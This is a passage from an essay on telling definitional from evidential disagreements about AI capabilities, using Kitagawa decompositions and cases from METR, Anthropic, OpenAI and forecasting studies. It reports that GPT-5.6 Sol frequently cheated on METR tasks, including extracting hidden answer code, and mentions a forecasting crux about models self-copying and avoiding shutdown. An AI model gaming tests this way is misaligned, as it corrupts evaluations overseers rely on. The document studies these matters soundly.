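Asking what would change each side's mind confirms that this part of the dispute is definitional. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and the towers with more than 12 disks, but kept their conclusion. They also explained that they had not let models use tools because doing so "does not improve their reasoning". A correct program therefore wouldn't change their verdict, and another faulty list of moves wouldn't change Lawsen's, since he regards listing moves as closer to typing than to reasoning. A model that could both write a correct program and list the moves correctly, on unfamiliar puzzles as well as famous ones, would satisfy all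 four rules and end the dispute.

Shojaee and colleagues defend their rule by comparing the puzzles to an exam in which students must integrate by hand. Software would give the right answer, but the teacher already has it and wants to know whether the student understands. This is a good reason for the rule if the aim is to find out what a model can work out unaided, but a poor one for a delivery company that needs a correct schedule and is happy for the model to run code.

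They also claim that a model that can't reliably carry out steps on its own can't be expected to write complex code. This claim is about the world, so researchers could test it by checking whether models that do better at listing moves also write better programs. It matters to the delivery company too, whichever meaning of "reasoning" the company prefers.

They also cite the philosopher John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a man follows rules to produce Chinese replies without understanding any Chinese. If they mean that real reasoning requires conscious understanding, the dispute may have reached one of Chalmers's basic terms, and no puzzle will resolve it. But experiments have already answered several of the debate's questions, so Dellibarda Varela and colleagues are too pessimistic in suspecting that the whole debate may ultimately be philosophical.

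### Two cases that look like definitional disputes

More testing is useless both when a test is faulty and when a definition is in dispute. The Apple team could have run River Crossing with six pairs any number of times, and the models would have scored zero every time because the puzzle had no solution. Both sides agreed on what a solution was, so the remedy was to repair the test.

A faulty test can also be too lenient. In Checker Jumping, a counter may jump only over one of the opposite colour. The automatic verifier that Utsho and colleagues describe confirms only that the middle square is occupied, so it would accept an illegal jump over a counter of the same colour. Comparing a test's rules with what it checks will often reveal such faults before anyone argues about definitions.

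In the other case, the claim is clear, but no realistic number of tests can establish it. In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) define a capability over a whole family of tasks, such as every addition problem with numbers up to a certain length, and ask when a limited number of questions can establish that a model has it.

About 9,600 randomly chosen questions are enough to estimate a model's average accuracy on a family of questions to within one percentage point with 95% confidence, however large the family is. If the claim covers $m$ unrelated settings, testers may need about $m$ times as many questions. They need far fewer if the settings overlap enough for one pool of questions to represent them all.

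Showing that a model never fails is much harder. Suppose there are $2^n$ possible questions and a model gets $M$ of them wrong. Wu and colleagues prove that, for broad classes of models, no method that uses far fewer than $2^n/M$ questions can reliably distinguish it from a perfect model. With $n = 40$ there are about 1.1 trillion questions. If the model fails on 1,000 of them, the chance that a million random questions include even one it gets wrong is less than one in a thousand.

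Two people who disagree about whether such a model is perfect have an evidential dispute. Without the word "perfect", they would still disagree about whether the model answers every question correctly, and both know that one wrong answer would refute that claim. They could try to settle it by examining the model's internals, since the proof applies only to testers who see nothing but its answers. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which errors may be anywhere, whereas real errors often follow patterns that testers can look for. The two could instead settle for a claim about average accuracy, as long as they say that it is a different claim.

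### Changing a definition after a bad result

People can reject an unwelcome result by calling the dispute definitional. A developer whose model fails a reasoning test can reply that the test measured something else, and a critic can respond to a pass by saying that real reasoning always required more. Either reply may be correct, since changing a definition is sometimes justified, as when physicists stopped defining temperature by the expansion of mercury. People therefore need a way to tell a justified revision from an evasion.

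The philosopher of science Imre Lakatos proposed a test for revisions to theories in a 1970 essay, "Falsification and the Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes". A revision is progressive if the new theory makes predictions that the old one did not, and some of them come true. It is degenerating if it only explains away existing results.

elsiejang1 gives a pair of examples from astronomy. In 1846 the planet Uranus was not following the path that Newton's laws predicted, and the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet was pulling on it. Astronomers found Neptune. He later explained a similar problem with Mercury by another unseen planet, Vulcan, which does not exist. Mercury's orbit made sense only after Einstein replaced Newton's theory of gravity in 1915. Both proposals were respectable when Le Verrier made them, because both told astronomers to look for something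 new. Only one succeeded.

The criterion has to apply to a definition together with a claim about what the things it covers will do, because a definition alone predicts nothing. Enthusiasts who say that reasoning means knowing the method can point to Lawsen's programs. But the Tower of Hanoi is a standard programming exercise, and Shojaee and colleagues think its solution is probably in the models' training data. The new definition would be worth adopting if it led to a new prediction, for example that models which reason in this sense will write working programs for puzzles with newly invented rules. If models failed at that, and the enthusiasts replied that reasoning had only ever meant knowing published methods, they would be retreating.

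Sceptics face the same test. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that models fail at River Crossing because large examples are rare on the web. If so, the puzzle should be very hard with 100 pairs, yet Gemini 2.5 Pro solved it. The revised paper excludes puzzles with six or more pairs, on the grounds that they need a larger boat, which changes the puzzle's structure. This is fair, given how simple the shuttle is. But the exclusion also removes cases where a model did well, so it needs a prediction of its own, for example that models will fail on short, unfamiliar puzzles whose solutions do not repeat. If models solved those too, and the sceptics excluded them in turn, the sceptics would be retreating as well.

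Lakatos set no deadline for a revision to succeed, and a view that looks degenerate can recover. People who change a definition can shorten the wait by stating their new prediction at the same time, as Le Verrier did when he told astronomers where to look for Neptune.

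## Calculating how much of a disagreement is definitional

Asking people to stop using a word or to compare their predictions can reveal that a dispute is partly definitional, but not how large that part is. Two statistical methods can give a rough estimate. One splits the gap between two people's confidence in a claim, and the other splits the uncertainty in a score. Both are adapted from other fields and are not established practice in AI assessment.

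### Splitting a gap in two

Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about whether a new model is general, and someone is about to test it. Anna thinks that the model will probably pass and that a pass would almost settle the question. Ben thinks that a pass is only slightly more likely than a fail and that it would be weak evidence that the model is general.

| Probability | Anna | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes | 0.8 | 0.6 |
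| It is general, if it passes | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| It is general, if it fails | 0.1 | 0 |
| It is general, overall | 0.74 | 0.12 |

The last row is calculated from the others. For Anna it is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and for Ben it is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Anna and Ben are 0.62 apart, partly because they expect different results and partly because they would draw different conclusions from the same result.

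Demographers have a similar problem with death rates. One town may have more deaths per 1,000 people than another because more of its residents are old, or because residents of the same age die more often. In 1955 the demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to calculate how much of the difference comes from each cause. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, set out her formula and show how it relates to a similar method in economics. *Understanding Differences in Cancer Survival between Populations* points out that the formula also works for probabilities.

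To apply it to Anna and Ben, let $T$ be the claim that the model is general and $r$ a possible test result. The results take the place of the age groups. The probability of each result, $P(r)$, takes the place of the share of people in an age group, and $P(T|r)$, the probability that the claim is true given that result, takes the place of the group's death rate. The gap is then

$$P_A(T)-P_B(T) = \underbrace{\sum_r \big[P_A(r)-P_B(r)\big]\,\overline{P(T|r)}}_{\text{evidential}} + \underbrace{\sum_r \overline{P(r)}\,\big[P_A(T|r)-P_B(T|r)\big]}_{\text{definitional}}$$

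where a bar means the average of Anna's and Ben's figures. The evidential part is (0.8 − 0.6) × 0.55 for a pass plus (0.2 − 0.4) × 0.05 for a fail, which comes to 0.10. The definitional part is 0.7 × (0.9 − 0.2) for a pass plus 0.3 × (0.1 − 0) for a fail, which comes to 0.52. On these figures, about 84% of the disagreement is definitional.

The 0.52 is also how far apart Anna and Ben should expect to be after the test. They will be 0.7 apart if the model passes and 0.1 apart if it fails, and weighting these gaps by Anna and Ben's average probability of each result gives 0.52. Someone deciding whether to pay for the test can expect it to reduce the disagreement by only 0.10.

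Using averages is one of several options. *Causal attribution by the chain rule* describes a version that holds death rates constant for the first part and uses the changed age mix for the second. This version gives an evidential part of 0.04 and a definitional part of 0.58 if we start from Ben's figures, or 0.16 and 0.46 if we start from Anna's. Kitagawa's averages are halfway between these. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which gives 0.04 evidential, 0.46 definitional and 0.12 for the interaction between the two, again starting from Ben's figures. The interaction arises because Anna is both more confident of a pass and readier to draw conclusions from one, and no fact determines how to divide it. The definitional part is much larger than any other part in every version, so the choice of version doesn't affect the diagnosis here, but it could if the parts were closer in size.

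The two parts can also cancel out. Suppose Anna thinks the model has a 90% chance of passing and would be 40% sure that it is general if it passed, while Ben thinks it has a 40% chance of passing and would be 90% sure that it is general if it passed. If both would rule out generality after a fail, each is now 36% sure that the model is general. They appear to agree, but the formula gives an evidential part of 0.325 and a definitional part of −0.325. If the model passes, their estimates will differ by 50 percentage points.

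### Beliefs hidden in the second part

It is safe to call the second part "definitional" only if the list of results is complete. Otherwise, the formula cannot distinguish between two reasons Anna may be 90% sure that a model which passes the test is general. She may use "general" loosely, or she may use it as strictly as Ben does but expect any model that passes this test to pass harder ones too.

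Medical researchers face the same difficulty. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer's disease* uses Kitagawa's method to compare deaths among women and men, and warns that the split is only arithmetic and doesn't identify causes. A difference in death rates at the same age could reflect differences in biology, care, diagnosis or how doctors fill in death certificates.

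Listing more results can expose the hidden beliefs. Suppose Anna and Ben add a second test, made up of jobs unlike anything in the first, and write down what they think about each combination:

| Result | Anna's probability | Ben's probability | General, for Anna | General, for Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both tests | 0.64 | 0.12 | 1 | 1 |
| Passes only the first | 0.16 | 0.48 | 0.5 | 0 |
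| Passes only the second | 0.02 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Fails both tests | 0.18 | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

Neither of them has changed their mind, and these figures give the same probabilities as before for the first test. But the evidential part is now 0.46 and the definitional part 0.16. Most of what looked like a disagreement about the word "general" was about whether the model would pass the second test. Their rules differ only for a model that passes the first test and fails the second.

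Anna's 0.5 suggests the list may still be incomplete. She might want to see a third test, or she might be unsure what she means by the word. Once everyone's answers in the last two columns are 0 or 1, their rules give definite verdicts, and any remaining difference is more likely to be definitional. Even then, one of them could be relying on an unlisted fact that they take for granted, so asking why they gave each verdict can help. A disagreement about how to combine scores, like the one over Systems A and B, would remain in the second part no matter how many tests they added.

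### Forecasters who could not close the gap

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes an attempt to find such hidden beliefs about a much larger question, whether AI will cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers organised an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Eleven experts who were worried about AI worked with eleven sceptics, nine of whom were "superforecasters" with excellent records in forecasting tournaments.

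The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on it, and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' median forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though several participants attributed their changes to events outside the project. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main reason they still disagreed.

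This lack of agreement is not unusual. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* asked researchers who had taken part in such projects whether they or their opponents had changed their beliefs. About 34% reported a change, 24% reported none, and 41% gave answers too complicated to classify as either.

The participants and organisers suggested about 250 ideas for cruxes, which in this project were short-term questions whose answers would change people's forecasts about the catastrophe. They turned the most promising ideas into precise questions, nearly all with answers due by 2030, and compared them using two measures. The value of information is how much one person expects the answer to change their forecast. The value of discrimination is how much closer two people should expect their forecasts to be once they know the answer, and it is negative if they should expect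 their forecasts to move further apart. Both measures weight each answer by how likely it is, so a question about a shocking event that almost nobody expects gets a low value.

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate a nearly perfect crux with two imaginary people, Alice and Bob. Alice puts the chance of extinction at 1% and Bob puts it at 40%. Both would put it at 90% if AI transformed the economy by 2030, and below 1% if it did not. Alice gives that transformation a 1% chance and Bob gives it 44%. Kitagawa's formula attributes about 99% of the gap between their extinction estimates to this difference, which is the evidential part of their disagreement.

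The best real crux, which was much weaker, was whether an independent evaluation group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown outside the laboratory. In the report's worked example of a typical pair, a sceptic with the alias Blake put the chance of this conclusion at 15%, and a worried participant with the alias Yael put it at 31.5%.

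| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | Blake | Yael | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the answer | 0.2% | 22.9% | 22.7 |
| If evaluators find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

A "yes" would widen the gap between the two, but both think a "no" is more likely, and a "no" would make Yael less worried. Rosenberg and colleagues combine the pair's forecasts into a 22% chance of a "yes" and report that the expected gap falls by 5.35%, to 21.48 points. Weighting the two gaps in the table by that chance gives a fall of about 4.5%, to about 21.7 points. The figures probably differ because the report calculates its measure on a logarithmic scale. By either calculation, the best question available would leave about 95% of the gap.

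Kitagawa's formula gives almost the same answer, with 0.9 points of the gap between Blake and Yael in the first part and 21.8 points in the second. Both were forecasting an existential catastrophe, which the study defined as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. Because they were forecasting the same event, automatically calling the second part definitional would wrongly imply that they were arguing almost entirely about a word.

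The 21.8 points must therefore come mostly from factual beliefs that the 2030 question did not cover. Rosenberg and colleagues report that the two groups disagreed about how soon AI will far surpass people, how often it will develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. When the study asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, the medians were 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. A vague question about whether AI is "dangerous" could therefore make the groups look close together or far apart, depending on the harms and period people had in mind.

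A better question would probably not have closed much more of the gap, because the sceptics' forecasts were too low for them to expect a large change. Someone who gives the catastrophe a 0.1% chance cannot consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising that forecast to 1%, because the possible later forecasts have to average 0.1%. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives a weaker reason, which is that when people disagree a lot, any single question is unlikely to do much, because if such a question existed they would already disagree less. This can't be a general rule, since Alice and Bob disagree a lot and have such a question. The study also examined cruxes one at a time, so it could not measure how much several answers together would help.

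Some cruxes had definitional problems of their own. One crux was whether there would be peer-reviewed examples of models pursuing "convergent instrumental subgoals", which are aims, such as acquiring resources, that are useful for almost any goal. A participant complained that every probability he gave depended on who was judging and what counted as an example. Even people who agreed on the answer could picture different events. For "an AI resists being shut down", someone who thinks AI is dangerous might picture it defying a government, while a sceptic might picture a harmless incident that technically qualifies. Treating both as the same result hides a factual disagreement in the second part of the formula.

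One question was whether at least three of five named AI safety researchers would halve their own estimates of the risk by 2030, and the answer was likely to widen disagreement. A worried participant called Riley gave a "yes" a 20% chance and would lower a forecast of 30% to 15% if it happened, or raise it to about 34% if it did not. A sceptic called Claire gave a "yes" a 1% chance and would keep the same forecast either way. Both think a "no" is more likely, and that answer would widen the gap between their forecasts. By Kitagawa's formula, the evidential part of the current gap is about −2 points, so their different expectations about these researchers make their forecasts slightly closer than they would otherwise be.

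The most informative question for each group was whether people it already trusted would change their minds. The sceptics trusted the superforecasters, and the worried group trusted the safety researchers. Relying on them may be sensible, since a trusted colleague's change of mind could signal new information, but it doesn't identify the fact that would justify the change.

### Which results to list

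Both calculations for Anna and Ben depended on someone listing the right results, which people don't always do well. The answers to six of the forecasting questions would not have changed the median participant's view in either group. One was whether the US economy would grow by at least 4% a year up to 2030, which the organisers had expected to matter.

*Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (Reber, Reber et al., 2026) tested whether language models are any better at this. Models worked through each forecasting question many times, and each run, or rollout, ended with a probability and the reasons for it. The study defines a crux as a smaller question on which the rollouts disagree and whose answer might have changed the conclusion. In a forecast of an airline's bankruptcy, for example, the rollouts might disagree about how much a rival's bankruptcy matters, which would make that a crux. The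 airline's cash would not be a crux if every rollout made the same assumption about it, however important the cash is.

The team compared three ways of finding cruxes. The first, which used the least compute, was to ask a model to predict them in advance. The second was to extract them from a single rollout, and the third was to compare many rollouts in pairs and note where they disagreed. The team ran the comparison on 15 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, with about 30 rollouts each, and on 59 games in a college basketball tournament, with nine rollouts each.

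The basketball games are a fairer test than the Metaculus questions because the model predicting the cruxes read all the scouting reports that the rollouts would use. On Metaculus, it saw only the question, while the rollouts could search the web. Even so, the cruxes it predicted for the basketball games had little to do with the ones that came up. For one game, it predicted a disagreement over whether free throws would be decisive, but the rollouts disagreed about things like whether one team had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier match. Letting the model read one rollout helped, but it still missed many cruxes. Two rollouts produced about four distinct cruxes per game and nine produced 28, with no sign of levelling off.

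Reber and colleagues report that the predicted cruxes matched the real ones less often than they did when the two lists were randomly shuffled together. Shuffling makes the lists alike, so it shows how much overlap to expect if the model's predictions came from the same source as the real cruxes. A model could have some foresight and still fall short of that. Another benchmark, CruxBench, suggests a little foresight. It scores a predicted crux by how far its answer moves a prediction market, and the best model scored 0.016 bits, compared with 0.007 for picking a moment at random.

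The study is about models and does not establish that people have the same blind spot. It also searched only for factual cruxes, since the prompt for comparing rollouts asked for questions about "an objective, verifiable fact". A disagreement about what a word means would not have qualified. But the study suggests a better way for Anna and Ben to build their list. They could each write out full judgements of several models, compare those judgements in pairs, and add the facts on which they differ. If they just asked each other in advance what matters, they might miss many of those facts.

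### Three scores from the same runs

The second calculation is useful when different scoring rules give different scores and each score is uncertain. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, had this problem in June 2026 when it was trying to measure the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. eWEEK's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) notes that this isn't how long the model can keep running.

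GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR normally counts such attempts as failures, but it also calculated what would happen under two other rules:

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
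| Discards the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | None given |

This looks like a definitional dispute, since the runs are the same and only the rule for counting them changes. Someone who wants to know whether the model can do the work within the rules has reason to count cheating as failure, while someone worried about what it could achieve by any means might count at least some of it as success. But even under METR's usual rule, the upper end of the interval is eight times the lower end, whereas the estimates from counting cheating runs as failures and from discarding them differ by a factor of only about six.

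Statisticians can compare these two kinds of spread with the law of total variance:

$$\text{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\text{E}\big[\text{Var}(X\mid D)\big]}_{\text{within rules}} + \underbrace{\text{Var}\big(\text{E}[X\mid D]\big)}_{\text{between rules}}$$

Here $D$ is the scoring rule and $X$ is the time horizon on a base-2 logarithmic scale, so each doubling counts as one step. The variance within rules is the average uncertainty that remains after someone has chosen a rule. The variance between rules is the spread that comes from the choice of rule.

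Only the failure and discarding rules have confidence intervals, so it is simplest to start with those two, weighted equally. If the uncertainty roughly follows a normal distribution, a 95% interval is about 3.92 standard deviations wide. The interval for failure spans 3 doublings, which gives a variance of 0.59, and the interval for discarding spans 9.8 doublings, which gives 6.22. The average variance within rules is 3.40. The two estimates are 2.65 doublings apart, so each is 1.33 from their mean, and the variance between rules is 1.33², or 1.76. The choice of rule accounts for 1.76 of the total variance of 5.16, or about 34%, so by this calculation the apparently definitional gap is mostly evidential.

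The main reason is a shortage of long tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR's tasks take people between a few minutes and a day, so an estimate of 71 hours extrapolates well beyond the test. Discarding the cheating attempts makes the shortage worse, because it leaves METR with no data for several of its informative long tasks. The interval for discarding accounts for about 91% of the uncertainty within rules. The rules therefore differ in how much evidence they leave as well as in what they count, and part of the difference between 11.3 and 71 hours may come from the missing tasks.

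The 34% is fragile, however:

| Rules compared | Centre used for each rule | Share between rules |
|---|---|---|
| Failure and discarding | METR's estimate | 34% |
| Failure and discarding | Middle of the interval on the log scale | 63% |
| All three, with success at 270 hours | METR's estimate | 51% |

The second row differs because its estimate, 71 hours, is far from the middle of its interval, which is about 385 hours on this scale. A normal distribution would put the estimate in the middle, so the approximation is poor for this rule. The third row assumes that the estimate under the rule that counts cheating as success is as uncertain as the other two are on average. METR says only that this estimate is beyond 270 hours. If it were 1,000 hours and nothing else changed, the share between rules would rise to about 67%. The calculation therefore supports only the weaker conclusion that the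 evidential part is large and that choosing a rule would leave much of the uncertainty in place, and it does not reliably show which part is larger.

The share also depends on how much evidence there is. If more long tasks halved the width of both intervals on the log scale and left the first two estimates unchanged, the share between rules would rise from 34% to 67%. This rise would come entirely from the drop in evidential uncertainty, since the rules would be as far apart as before. A low share is therefore a reason to collect more data first, but it does not show that the definition is unimportant.

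METR does not consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol would not enable fully automated AI research, relying on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. OpenAI had to approve the post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

A better test could reduce both parts. METR believes prompts and the wording of task instructions can affect how often a model cheats. Its three rules differ only in how they score attempts that involve cheating. Clearer instructions and fewer loopholes would therefore bring the three estimates closer together and yield usable data from more of the long tasks.

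## What assessment programmes can build in

METR got three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol by scoring the same runs under three rules. A laboratory, public institute or standards body can plan that kind of comparison before testing, when nobody yet knows which rule will favour whom.

### A table of verdicts

The sequence has five steps:

1. Write down the claim and an operational definition of its central term, including the procedure, the pass mark, the harness and any comparison group.
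2. Collect rival definitions from the people who will use the result, and ask each of them to confirm that the written version is the one they mean.
3. Run the test and record how uncertain the result is.
4. Work out the verdict under every definition, and whether better data could plausibly change it.
5. Publish the verdicts side by side, with the date.

In the fourth step, the programme decides where to direct its effort. If better data could change a verdict, it should pay for more tests. If the verdicts are firm but differ between definitions, it should identify the decision that depends on the claim and choose a definition suited to that decision, or give the definitions separate names. If the verdicts are firm and agree, it can stop.

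Existing tools cover parts of this. *Theory Trace Card* (2026) proposes a short form for tests of social abilities. The form records how a benchmark defines a capability, which parts of that capability the tasks exercise, and what people may infer from the scores. Teams can fill it in without agreeing on a single theory. Freiesleben and Zezulka treat validation as a loop, so a team that narrows its claim to fit the evidence must then check the narrower claim in the same way.

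Anthropic's figures on its own research show what a table of verdicts looks like. In Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, the company introduced an index of how much of its AI research and development (R&D) its Claude models do. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that the index uses a scale devised by the research group Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (no human involvement). At AL3 the AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, where Anthropic says that Claude "leads", it completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Suppose someone claims that AI now does most of this work:

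| What "AI does the work" requires | Share in August 2026 | Verdict on "most" | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI at least collaborates (AL3 or above) | Over 90% | Yes | Raters overrated almost half of it |
| AI at least leads (AL4 or above) | 26% | No | Raters underrated more than a third of the AL3 work |
| AI works alone (AL5) | 0% | No | Raters missed full autonomy in half of all the work |

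The verdicts differ, and only very large rating errors would change any of them, so more ratings would do little to settle this dispute. Which row to use depends on the question. The last row shows whether people still supervise the work, and the second shows how much of it they still direct closely.

### Who decides that Claude "leads"

Accuracy matters much more for the trend. Anthropic says the 26% figure was below 1% in February 2026, and readers will want to know how fast it is still rising. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, says Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents. It sorted them into a tree with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Claude then studied how staff carried out the tasks, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the levels.

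The boundary between close direction and supervision is difficult to judge. If a researcher corrects Claude's plan six times before it produces a working experiment, one rater might choose AL3 and another AL4. Even a small error rate here can noticeably change the result because so much of the work is at AL3. If the evaluator wrongly rated 10% of AL3 work as AL4 and made no other mistakes, the true figure would be about 19%, not 26%.

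When Claude rates Claude's work, the evaluator may share the blind spots of the model it is rating. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic acknowledges this risk and the lack of a standard method. An inexpensive check would be to have two people rate each of 400 randomly chosen tasks without seeing Claude's ratings. This would estimate a share near 26% to within about four percentage points. If the human raters agree with each other but not with Claude, the evaluator is at fault. If they often disagree with each other, "leads" needs a clearer definition.

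Even perfect ratings of the fraction of work done by AI would miss how AI changes what work a company does, an objection raised in a reader's comment on Redwood Research's blog. If Claude ran thousands of cheap experiments that nobody would otherwise have run, its share of the work would rise without replacing any human effort. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, propose tracking several measures together, including the share of R&D spending that goes to capital. Nobody has to decide who led a task to measure capital's share, but it can't show whether the research is going faster.

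### A doubling and its causes

Anthropic has a separate threshold for speed. Its early warning for automated R&D is a sustained doubling of the pace of AI progress that is attributable to AI. This is much clearer than "AGI", but someone still has to decide how to measure progress, which earlier period to compare it with, how long the doubling must last and how much of the speedup to attribute to AI.

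METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that it didn't adequately support its conclusion about automated R&D. The report relied partly on a staff survey, which METR considered weak evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. People are also poorly calibrated when they answer such surveys.

The next report, in August, said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version stated this with less certainty. It gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR used figures from the private version to calculate a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

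The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* summarises METR's 11-week investigation, published in November. Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before on an index of benchmark scores (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, and attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

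"Most" leaves a wide range, and the word "attributable" adds a definitional problem. Suppose AI accounts for 60% of the acceleration. One could give it 60% of the extra speed, or one could treat the causes as multiplying each other and give it 60% of the increase on a logarithmic scale:

| Rule | Central estimate | Range from METR's interval | Has it doubled? |
|---|---|---|---|
| All acceleration counts | 1.9 | 1.5 to 2.8 | Undecided |
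| 60% of the extra speed | 1.54 | 1.3 to 2.08 | Probably not |
| 60% on a logarithmic scale | 1.47 | 1.28 to 1.85 | No |

The 60% figure is only an illustration. If AI's share were 90%, both ways of dividing the credit would give ranges that include 2. Better evidence about that share would therefore be useful even before anyone chooses a method. Anthropic could collect it by withholding its best models from randomly chosen projects and comparing their progress with that of the rest. This would also give "attributable" a practical meaning, although results from small projects may not reflect what happens when a whole company speeds up.

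Staff reports don't avoid the problem. METR found that employees who used the most capable internal model considered themselves about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Anthropic had argued earlier that reaching a doubling through staff productivity would take an uplift about ten times larger than it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as about 40-fold and rejects it. It guesses that a fivefold acceleration of research labour would be enough, and estimates that another forecasting group's model implies about eightfold. If the 12-fold figure were accurate and measured the same thing, Anthropic would be past a doubling by either of those estimates, but not by its own. The disagreement is mostly about how research works, so evidence could narrow it. But "12 times as productive" might mean finishing the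 old tasks in a twelfth of the time, or producing far more work of lower value, so survey designers have to ask respondents which they mean.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models the company had in mid-July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the danger. A programme should therefore record its verdict on a threshold separately from its verdict on the risk.

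### From "cannot rule out" to "meets"

Under OpenAI's written definition, a model reaches Critical, the highest level of cyber capability, if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems without human help. Hardened systems have extra protections against attack. A model also reaches Critical if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

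OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) said that the company could not rule out this level for its coming model Astra, citing preliminary evaluations from the previous few days. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) still described the evidence as preliminary. *Path to Astra* (1 September 2026) said that OpenAI had run more evaluations and now believed Astra met the threshold. The two conditions had not changed, so the verdict changed mainly because of new evidence.

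OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the main tests. Company experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and an operating-system kernel. They supervised it for safety but gave it no ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version of the browser that turned out to lack some protections. It adapted the attack to the official release in another 12 hours. Within 12 hours, it also found a way to gain full privileges in the operating system.

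In its own tests, the security company Irregular found that Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the main set, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. But Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* also reports that most of the Medium and Hard challenges remained unsolved, that Astra solved none in the most difficult group, and that Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target.

These results don't determine by themselves how many systems are "many" or how much protection makes a system "hardened". At least three readings are possible:

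| Reading of the threshold | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| It is enough that Critical capability can't be ruled out | Preliminary tests in August | Yes, from 7 August |
| Working attacks on a few widely used, protected products are enough | The browser and the operating system | Yes, by 1 September |
| Attacks must succeed on many fully hardened targets | None succeeded in Irregular's tests | Not shown |

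The last two verdicts may also differ because the test conditions differed. OpenAI gave Astra web access and up to 64 helper agents, whereas Irregular kept its tests off the public internet. Running tests on the same targets under both sets of conditions would show how much of the difference comes from the set-up and how much from different interpretations of "hardened".

The first reading suits a rule that triggers precautions. On 7 August, OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter controls, without waiting for certainty. The same reading would be a poor rule for advertising what the model can do, because a company could meet the threshold by testing too little to rule anything out. A threshold should therefore state who bears the burden of proof as well as what they have to prove.

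### Who gives the verdict

Even a careful definition needs somebody to interpret it, and contracts provide one model for assigning that role. In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a declaration, and Microsoft would keep its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until then or until 2030, whichever came first. In the announcement, the companies did not name the panel's members or the test they would apply.

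A panel limits the influence of the company that wants a particular verdict, but it doesn't supply a definition. In April 2026 the companies amended the agreement so that the revenue payments run until 2030 regardless of OpenAI's technical progress. For those payments, they replaced a disputed word with a date, which is often the best remedy when the parties need certainty more than they need to resolve the dispute.

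Forecasting sites have to give verdicts all the time. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" when the question is clear but the facts are not, for example because reports conflict, and as "annulled" when the facts are clear but the question is not. The first resembles an evidential bottleneck and the second a definitional one. Forecasters get no score in either case, which is fair to them but wastes their work and removes the hardest terms from their records.

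More detailed questions are annulled less often, but the detail creates other problems. Metaculus's long-running question about "weakly general" AI requires a single system to perform several specific feats, including passing the kind of conversation test that would have won a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest last held in 2019. Forecasters therefore have to predict both what AI will be able to do and how moderators will apply the standard of a defunct contest.

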